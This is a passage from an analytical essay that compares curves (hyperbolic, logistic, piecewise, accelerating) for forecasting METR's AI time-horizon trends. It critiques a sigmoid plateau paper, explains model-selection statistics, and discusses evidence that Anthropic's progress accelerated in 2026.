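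The curve fitted the past because the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population. Plausibly, this happened because more people made more discoveries and could cooperate on a larger scale, which let them produce more food and survive more dangers, so more of their children lived. AI-driven research would work through a similar loop, in which better AIs produce better research, which in turn produces better AIs.

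The population feedback loop then stopped working because people had fewer children as incomes rose and education and contraception spread, even though they could have fed more. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Biology would have prevented the population from following the formula indefinitely anyway. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the formula reaches infinity. To stay on the curve in May 2025, the population would have had to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

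The hyperbola's failure did not show in the population totals until the mid-1990s, when the population fell below the curve. In 1975 the world had half a billion more people than the hyperbola predicted, so a check then would have suggested that the forecast was too low. The failure showed earlier in the growth rate. By 1980 the formula implied growth of more than 2% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8% and no longer rising.

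The 1960 paper gave its date a margin of about five and a half years either way, which covered errors in fitting the hyperbola but not the possibility that population growth would stop being hyperbolic. A forecast from a hyperbola fitted to time horizons would have the same weakness. Horizons could stay above the fitted curve for years after the feedback had begun to weaken, for example because research had run short of chips. The doubling time would be a better warning sign, because it has to keep shrinking for growth to remain hyperbolic.

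## Sigmoid growth over time and the case for a plateau

World population left the hyperbola because its growth slowed, and nothing in the formula allowed for that. A logistic curve has a slowdown built in. Applied to time horizons, the equation is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=g\,h\left(1-\frac{h}{K}\right)$$

where $h$ is the horizon, $K$ is its ceiling and $g$ is the growth rate while $h$ is still far below $K$. The solution is

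$$h(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-g(t-t_0)}}$$

with the inflection point at $t_0$, when the horizon is exactly $K/2$. If $K$ is below the level that someone judges hazardous, the threshold crossing never comes. The forecaster therefore needs to know $K$, which early data barely constrain.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The bracket $1-h/K$ is the share of the original growth rate that remains. It is also the ratio between the logistic curve and the exponential that it resembled at the start. Suppose horizons at first double every four months:

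| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Current pace, as a doubling time | Shortfall against the exponential | Delay in reaching this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 months | 10% | 0.6 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 25% | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 50% | 4 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 90% | 13 months |

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its slope on a log plot has dropped by 10%. Measured horizons usually have a factor-of-two error, so a 10% change can't be detected in any single measurement. Even at the inflection point, the logistic is only a factor of two below the exponential it followed early on. Measuring many models helps, but the forecaster doesn't know the original growth rate either, and an exponential fitted with a slightly longer doubling time can account for much of the shortfall.

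The last column shows that a ceiling well above a threshold hardly affects the crossing date. If the threshold is a tenth of the ceiling, the delay is about two and a half weeks. A plateau matters to a hazard forecast mainly when the ceiling is below the threshold or just above it.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty of estimating a sigmoid's ceiling to two terms in its equation. The growth term dominates early on, so early data show how fast the curve rises. The damping term, $1-h/K$, dominates after the inflection point, so only later data reveal much about the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) illustrates the same problem with an example in which estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve from its early and middle stretches produces an extremely wide confidence region.

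Better measurements might not solve this. Three perfect measurements determine a logistic curve, but only if the process is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a damping term that stays at 1 until the curve reaches half its ceiling, then falls linearly to zero. Growth is exponential until the halfway point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period would fit any higher ceiling equally well. Other sigmoids are asymmetric, such as the Gompertz curve, which is common in studies of technology adoption and has its inflection point at 37% of its ceiling instead of the logistic curve's 50%.

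They also ran a simulation in which the true curve was logistic with a ceiling of 1. They took five noisy measurements before the inflection point, the last at about 27% of the ceiling, and estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages are close to the true ceiling, but the prior gave equal probability to every ceiling from 0 to 2, so its midpoint was already correct. Estimates from single trials were also much less certain than the average.

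#### Fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Fitted sigmoids are also biased. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that they flatten "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure permits. Sandberg and colleagues found that estimates made before the inflection point tend to place that point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating a ceiling estimated this early as a lower bound.

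Their examples include a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted COVID-19 infections would total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Forecasts of peak oil have a longer record of failure. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. US production did peak in 1970, but world production kept growing, and later forecasters repeatedly announced an imminent peak.

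Both works describe a remedy, which is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling. Another rule of thumb is that forecasts become reliable once the curve has passed a third of its ceiling, but it is hard to apply because the forecaster has to know the ceiling first.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

The best-known case for a plateau in AI is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026 by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. It argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR's original paper had mentioned fitting a sigmoid and finding an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June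 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to expose the fragility of existing forecasts, not to make a rigorous one of their own. The later version is a position paper for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Its title is firmer (*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*), but it keeps the disclaimer and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

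#### Squared minutes

The numerical evidence is that the sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The sizes of these figures imply that they are in squared minutes, so a typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

When a curve is fitted to horizons in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. If the curve puts GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes 20% too high, the squared error is about 750. If it puts GPT-4's horizon at 2 minutes instead of 4, the squared error is only 4. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which measures errors as proportions, so the GPT-4 error counts over ten times as much as the GPT-5 error.

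Only five of the 15 models came out in 2025, and the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters. The horizons of those five, measured in minutes, rose roughly in a straight line, as the middle of a sigmoid does. The scoring also favoured the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR's curve minimises error in logs. They acknowledge that the comparison is neither fair nor rigorous, and that it uses the same data as the fitting.

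A large squared error for an exponential is not a sign of a slowdown if the new models were ahead of the curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates from summer 2025 as 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. A simple exponential that starts at one hour in mid-March 2025 and doubles every seven months gives about 67, 87 and 96 minutes on their release dates. METR's fitted line is not identical to this one, but a seven-month exponential seems to have fitted 2025 badly because its predictions were too low.

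#### The implied ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025, when the horizon was roughly 103 minutes, between o3's 92 and Grok 4's 110. The fitted ceiling is therefore a little under three and a half hours. A Gompertz curve with the same inflection point would have a ceiling of about 4 hours 40 minutes.

One measurement had already exceeded both ceilings. In December 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reported METR's estimate for a model that is not in Ge and colleagues' data. The 95% interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, provided much stronger evidence against the sigmoid, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an interval that began at 5.3 hours.

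METR had revised its tasks in between, which makes the comparison less direct. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the fitted ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours, at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Other evidence still puts Opus 4.6 well above that. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When METR counted every longer task as taking eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by just 10 to 15%. A systematic error in the human times would not explain the gap either, because it would change the ceiling and Opus 4.6's horizon by the same factor.

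The single sigmoid was wrong within weeks of its publication. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is about eight times the original ceiling. That figure comes from harder tasks, so it is not directly comparable, but the new tasks would have to inflate horizons fivefold to explain the gap between 27 hours and even the adjusted ceiling.

### Multiplying sigmoids

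Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, with an explanation of why growth might have looked exponential so far. They divide ability into a base part, from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning part, from training models to work through problems step by step. The parts multiply:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids for the base and reasoning parts, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their contributions. For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. Multiplying the two parts makes sense because reasoning is useless without a good base model and greatly increases what a good one can do. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

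#### The theorem in steps

A theorem in the paper describes what happens when several technologies of this kind multiply. It simplifies the model to a product of $n$ sigmoids with equal steepness and evenly spaced inflection points:

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(x-i\alpha),\qquad \alpha\ge 2$$

where $x$ is time and $\alpha$ is the gap between inflection points. Well before its inflection point, each sigmoid grows like $e^x$. Well after it, the sigmoid is close to 1 and contributes no more growth.

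At the start, all $n$ factors are growing, so their product grows like $e^{nx}$. After the first inflection point, one factor has stopped and the product grows like $e^{(n-1)x}$. The exponent loses another unit at each inflection point. Once the last factor has passed its own, the product lies between ¼ and 1 and can grow no further. With three technologies and a gap of 4, the numbers are:

| Time | Technologies still growing | Doubling time |
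|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0 | 5.7 |

Between the first and last inflection points, the logarithm of $f$ is approximately $-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(n-x/\alpha)^2$, a parabola that rises more and more slowly and levels off at the last inflection point. Over a short stretch, the parabola can look like a straight line, so $f$ can appear to grow exponentially.

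But METR's doubling time became shorter, and the theorem's curve can only slow down, because every technology in it contributes its full growth rate from the beginning. The fitted model can accelerate, because its reasoning factor stays near 1 until reasoning models appear and then rises steeply. The proof supports the claim that a fixed set of technologies must level off, but it doesn't explain the acceleration since 2024.

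#### How the two-part model did

The premise that reasoning was a new source of growth has independent support. Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that reasoning models seemed to have driven the acceleration it found in three of its measures.

The paper's error figures are weak evidence on whether the components are sigmoids, because much of the spread in them comes from the fitting method and not from the functional form. Ge and colleagues tried the two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids and got a squared error of 2,875, against 204 with sigmoids. But the exponential version becomes a plain exponential when $\gamma_2$ is zero, so if it were fitted the same way as METR's curve, it could not exceed that curve's error of 340. The two-part sigmoid likewise includes the single sigmoid as a special case, yet the single sigmoid's error was only 27. Both two-part models did worse than their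 simpler special cases because Ge and colleagues had fitted them to different data, the successes and failures on individual tasks.

The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. A seven-month doubling time from one hour in March 2025 gives roughly five hours for that date. Each of its two components can at most double after its inflection point, so the forecast horizon could never exceed about four times that, or 20 hours. The two-part model therefore stayed consistent with the measurements for longer than the single sigmoid, but the 27 hours measured in November exceeds its limit too, subject to the same caution about the change of tasks. METR's seven-month exponential was also too low by then, though unlike the sigmoid it has no upper limit.

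OpenAI's loss record gives a separate check on the base part. Loss was flat in the years before 2026 and then fell steeply, so the apparent plateau in base ability was, at least at OpenAI, a pause rather than the top of a sigmoid.

### Does growth need new breakthroughs?

One argument for a plateau is unaffected by these failures because it doesn't depend on any fitted date. Every technology has limits, so growth continues only as long as new technologies arrive. Ge and colleagues read METR's extrapolation as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming, which they don't think is guaranteed.

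If each technology multiplies the horizon by $M$ before its gains level off, and a new one arrives every $T$ months, the horizon doubles on average every $T\ln 2/\ln M$ months. If a new technology arrives each year and multiplies the horizon by ten, the doubling time is 3.6 months, the same as the latest estimate. Starting from 27 hours, reaching a horizon of one working month requires a further factor of six, which one such technology could provide. Reaching 80,000 hours, a 40-year career, requires three and a half of them in succession. The need for breakthroughs is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that the horizon will cross a distant threshold than a near one.

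US oil production shows how hard it is to tell a final ceiling from the limit of one technology. Production declined for decades after 1970, as Hubbert's curve implied, until hydraulic fracturing lifted it above the old record in 2018. A forecaster in 1990 would have had excellent evidence for the first sigmoid but no evidence that a new technology would start a second.

#### Where reasoning might run out

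*METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave a reason to expect slower growth. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. While that share was small, developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets. Afterwards, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures, which showed a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Even if growth slows to threefold a year, it would still be exponential rather than a plateau, and horizons would eventually cross every threshold.

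Reasoning could also level off on some kinds of work before others. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

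Sandberg and colleagues describe a similar problem in the spread of new products. Early sales come entirely from enthusiasts, so if ordinary customers behave differently, the early curve can't be used to predict what they will do. Rapid progress on checkable tasks might likewise be a poor guide to progress on tasks that need judgement. But low scores at one date show only that models are behind on such work, not that their progress on it has stopped. The same applies to Naam's finding that horizons on real work inside AI companies are much shorter than the benchmark suggests.

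An apparent bend in METR's chart could also come from the scale. Horizons should grow more slowly once they pass the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found, and a forecaster could mistake this slowdown for an approaching ceiling.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the plateau argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential must end, but denies that this makes the end likely to come just when someone analyses the data. UN demographers repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for solar power's growth. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues first in this list of mistakes because the next model released after their analysis was far above their curve.

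The list consists of failures chosen to make the point, so it doesn't show how often plateau forecasts fail. Alexander's own example of airspeed is a series of sigmoids that did level off. Three or four generations of engine each raised the record, until the last reached about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

Alexander's more general argument concerns the burden of proof. Someone who predicts a plateau from knowledge of how AI progresses should have a model that covers such things as the growth of data centres and the improvement of algorithms, and should be able to say where existing models go wrong. Someone who claims no such knowledge needs a default, and Alexander proposes Lindy's Law: the median forecast is that a trend will last as long again as it has lasted so far. On this rule, the chance that a trend of age $A$ ends within a further time $s$ is

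$$P=\frac{s}{A+s}$$

Dating the trend from 2019 makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two more years.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. At the doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a working month about nine and a half months after November 2026, and 80,000 hours about three and a half years after that date. If the trend dates from GPT-2's release in February 2019, the chances that it breaks before reaching these two levels are 9% and 31%. But under Alexander's rule, the trend's age is measured from its last change, and the doubling time shortened around 2024. Counting from the start of that year raises the chances to 21% and 54%. Sandberg and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning for dating an inflection point only when the starting time is known.

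Lindy's Law doesn't specify whether the trend will speed up or slow down when it breaks. The trend accelerated around 2024 and could do so again at the next break, so the chance under this rule that a plateau comes first is lower than any of these figures.

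## What the data can and cannot say about which curve is right

Whether a trend has already sped up or slowed down is partly a statistical question, but comparing how closely each curve fits the data is not enough to answer it. A flexible curve, such as a quadratic, always fits at least as closely as a simpler special case, such as a straight line. Statisticians therefore penalize each curve for the number of parameters it has, or test it on data that were not used to fit it.

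### Charging for parameters

Two common scores add a penalty to the misfit:

$$\text{AIC}=-2\ln L+2k,\qquad \text{BIC}=-2\ln L+k\ln n$$

$L$ is the probability that the best-fitting version of the curve gives to the data, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of measurements. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well a curve would predict new data from the same range. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates how strongly the data favour one functional form over another. Lower scores are better on both. A BIC difference of $\Delta$ corresponds to odds of about $e^{\Delta/2}$ in favour of the curve with the lower score, so a six-point difference means odds of about 20 to 1.

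Suppose that the best time horizon starts at one minute, doubles twice a year for 18 months, and then doubles four times a year for another 18 months. METR measures 15 models released at even intervals, each with the usual factor-of-two margin of error. Suppose also that the measurements lie exactly on the true curve, which isolates the effect of shape. A forecaster fits a straight line, a quadratic and a line with one bend to the logarithm of the horizon.

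| Curve | Parameters | Misfit | AIC | BIC | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.4 | 5.3 hours | 15 hours | 336 hours |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 9.3 hours | 54 hours | 35,900 hours |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 8.5 hours | 34 hours | 2,185 hours |

Both scores count heavily against the straight line. Real measurement errors would move its score by about seven points relative to the bent line's, so 15 models would usually, but not always, be enough to reject it.

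The quadratic also does slightly better on both scores than the bent line, even though the bent line is the true curve. The two curves are never more than 23% apart during the three years of data, and both scores penalize the bent line for its extra parameter. Two years after the data end, their forecasts differ by a factor of 16.

### Predicting what the fit left out

Leave-one-out scoring removes one observation, refits the curve and records the logarithm of the probability that the new fit gives to the missing observation. It repeats this for every observation and adds up the results. Statisticians call the total ELPD-LOO, and higher is better. The method needs no separate penalty for complexity, because a curve that follows the noise predicts the missing points badly. With plenty of data, it usually ranks curves much as AIC does.

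Nearly every held-out point has neighbours on both sides, so predicting it mostly tests interpolation. This is an even weaker test of a trend when each observation is an AI's result on a single task, because removing one result leaves a couple of hundred others for the same AI. Those determine its ability almost completely, whatever the shape of the trend.

Leaving out whole groups of tasks has the same limitation. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. This shows how well a success curve predicts results on new tasks for AIs that METR has already tested, but it doesn't test forecasts for future dates.

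Expanding-window cross-validation tests extrapolation. The forecaster fits each curve to the data up to some date, predicts what came next, adds one observation and starts again. This tests the curves only as far ahead as the forecaster predicts. In the example, the quadratic gives 54 hours and the bent line 34 hours six months after the data end, which are too close to distinguish with a single measurement that could be off by a factor of two. A two-year test would easily separate them, but checking each prediction would take two more years of data, and few measures of AI ability have existed long enough to provide many such tests.

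### Four trajectories through METR's task results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, compares four trends by leave-one-out scoring. METR estimates a horizon for each AI and then fits a line through the horizons, while the reanalysis estimates everything together. In its model, each AI has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends on the logarithm of its length plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. The four trends for ability over time are a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in horizons.

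The four scores lie within about six points of one another, and the predicted success rates are almost equally accurate. Six points would mean odds of 400 to 1 if they were exact, but differences between leave-one-out totals have sampling errors of their own, and the author treats the four fits as equally good. The forecasts for the 50% horizon are much further apart:

| Trend in ability | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
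|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for the one-month horizon and two years and seven months apart for the 125-year horizon, which the author discusses as a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. For the one-month horizon, this gap is smaller than either curve's own interval. The S-curve, by contrast, never reaches that horizon.

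The "month" here seems to mean about 720 clock hours, not 167 working hours. The straight-line model has a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1). If horizons grew at that rate from Claude Opus 4.5's, which was a little over five hours in November 2025, they would reach 167 hours in September 2027, a year before the date in the table, and 720 hours in mid-2028. The table's dates are therefore not comparable with forecasts for a working month.

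The power law could have represented acceleration or slowdown, and it fit the data better with acceleration. The S-curve's good score is consistent with this, because an S-curve can accelerate first and level off later, whereas a power law has to keep bending in the same direction. The data are evidence against a slowdown that lasted the whole period, but they provide much less evidence about one that was just beginning.

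The author warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as exact. The analysis also leaves out some standard checks, including a test of whether different priors would change the results.

#### The exchange with METR's staff

A commenter from METR noted that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. The author refitted all four trends to the full data and found them within about three points of each other. The older models introduce a visible kink that no single smooth trend follows well. The author did not try a line with a breakpoint, an obvious candidate, because the fits take so long to run.

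Most of the discussion was about reliability. The reanalysis claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task of that length. The horizon for a random task is shorter, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. On the straight line, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for average tasks and in October 2030 for random tasks.

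METR's staff replied that their logistic curve already pools the easy and hard tasks of each length, which makes it closer to the random-task version. The author conceded that it was wrong to say METR measured average tasks, but still doubted that METR's figure matched either definition. For a model that was apparently Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

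A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's. The results probably disagree because METR estimated the length of some tasks without timing anyone. The statistician recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The reanalysis treats these errors as real differences in difficulty, which shortens the horizon for a random task. The tenfold claim is therefore doubtful. However, the dispute is about the level of the trend and gives no reason to prefer any one of the four shapes.

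### Eight curves tested six months ahead

In April 2026, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to compare eight curves. In the equations below, $y$ is a capability score or the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and $t$ is time.

| Curve | Equation | Meaning for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a jump and a new doubling time |
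| Piecewise line | a line with at most one breakpoint | doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | doubling time shrinks slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | doublings per year rise steadily |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | doubling time shrinks |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | infinite at a finite date |

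The study applied them to four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code. For METR's horizons, the first predictions used data up to January 2024. Epoch mainly tested predictions six months ahead, which was a compromise between making a real forecast and working with a short record. The main conclusions held when Epoch repeated the work with different selections of models, including daily series designed so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

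Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, and their trend was two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting, though WeirdML V2 also had the shortest record. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

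The winning curve fits a separate line to reasoning models, which no forecaster could have done before OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The split describes that change well in hindsight but does not predict the next one. It also does not isolate the cause, because heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of computing power while answering arrived in the same few months.

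#### Why the accelerating curves stayed together

Epoch tested the rankings by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series. If a curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counted it among the best. Several accelerating curves usually qualified, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. It describes the procedure as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

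Six months is too short to tell such curves apart, as the worked example showed. There were also few independent tests, because only about four separate six-month periods fit between January 2024 and April 2026, and the many overlapping windows include many of the same unexpected results.

The newest models matter most for the shape of the curve, but their measurements are the least certain. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Claude Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for that result ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In the worked example, moving the last of the 15 measurements from one end of that interval to the other would change the quadratic's curvature by about as much as the fitted curvature itself. Epoch's fits give every observation equal weight, so they don't account for the greater uncertainty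 in the newest measurements.

None of the eight curves approaches a ceiling, and the five smooth accelerating ones cannot slow down. The study therefore compares steady growth with accelerating growth and does not test whether a plateau is near.

### Dating a breakpoint

To find a breakpoint, a forecaster tries many dates, fits a line on each side and keeps the date with the smallest error. The forecaster then uses BIC to judge whether the improvement in fit justifies the extra parameters. Trying many dates makes it more likely that one of them will fit an accidental kink, so a break found this way needs stronger evidence than one at a date chosen beforehand.

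An analysis on LessWrong applied this method to METR's record-setting models and found that a bent line had a better BIC than a straight one. It then refitted the bent line a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models, a procedure closely related to the bootstrap. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024. Half of the estimates fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95% came before mid-May, four months before o1-preview. A few were as early as the start of 2023.

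Each trial kept most of the same models, so the spread understates the uncertainty. For a well-behaved estimate, the true spread would be about twice as wide, which would still put the upper end before September 2024.

Reasoning models could explain the faster trend despite the bend's early date. A bent line has no gap, so if reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper slope, the fit tends to put the bend before the jump, where the old and new lines meet. For example, if the slope doubled and the jump was worth five months of progress at the old rate, the lines would meet five months before the jump, in April. The stronger objection is that several models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. Some commenters, however, suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, owed its programming skill to an early use of reinforcement learning.

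Epoch AI estimates a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. The date for METR's horizons differs by about six months from the other analysis of them. Both analyses find that the trend changed, and a forecast made in late 2026 depends much more on the slope after the break than on its exact date.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most important breakpoint of 2026 is the one METR reported at Anthropic in November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic invited METR while preparing to go public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating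 AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR accepts no payment for such work.

METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

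With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

The choice of breakpoint strongly affects the estimated acceleration. In Anthropic's estimates from the spring, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86 times, with a break at Claude Opus 4.5. With a break at Opus 4.6, the next Opus release, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The later break left very few models for calculating the new slope, and one of them was Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points above Opus 4.6 only two months later.

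#### A jump or a new slope

Mythos Preview raises the possibility that Anthropic's scores jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks this is a valid reading of the public models alone, but not of the full data. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single jump can't easily explain the later scores of those models.

A jump combined with a smaller change of slope remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI redraw METR's chart in several ways. A version with a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research, raised the ratio to 1.69. A forecaster who accepts the jump should extend the gentler slope that follows it, because a one-off gain will not repeat every year.

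dprkay also notes that people design benchmarks in response to new models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks, which might make index scores fall on straight lines. The error bars are large enough that the apparent pattern could even be noise.

Different indices don't have to show the same break. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the high end of Epoch's. Todd gives Anthropic's index more weight because programming matters more for speeding up AI research. That is a reason to watch Anthropic's index for signs of feedback, but a threshold in another field may call for a different index.

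### One speed-up per developer

nostalgebraist, who dates OpenAI's speed-up to 2024 and Anthropic's to late 2025, proposes a simpler history in which each company roughly doubled its pace once. Both moved in roughly straight lines before and after. The best score in the industry followed OpenAI after the first change and Anthropic after the second, which makes it look as if one trend had accelerated twice. If the whole frontier had doubled its speed each time, it would now be moving four times as fast as at the start, and it isn't.

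On this account, Anthropic's acceleration may be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist points out that nobody attributed OpenAI's change in 2024 to AI systems helping with research, because the agents of that time were not good enough. The account also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and so already includes most of OpenAI's faster period.

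The timing matches imperfectly, because Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, months before its trend changed. The explanation therefore holds only if the large-scale version of the training came later. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% applies only to the current acceleration.

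Capability improves through larger training runs and better methods. If the runs grow no faster than before, better methods must account for all the acceleration, and Cotra calculates that METR's explanation then requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. If progress in methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Self-reports are weak evidence, but a figure of two or three would have counted against METR's explanation.

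The two accounts imply different curves. If a late change in training methods is the cause, Anthropic's progress would follow a new straight line until the gains run out. If AI assistance is the cause, a straight line is harder to justify, because discoveries keep getting harder, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. If that contribution grows faster than necessary, progress accelerates again. Anthropic's next few models should help to distinguish these possibilities, provided the models are scored on an index that does not change in the meantime.

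### Where judgement has to take over

The data can rule out a curve that misses them by more than measurement error can explain. A constant rate of progress since 2023 fits three of Epoch's four measures poorly, and Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid failed once new models passed its ceiling. But when two curves fit about equally well, the data barely change their relative odds.

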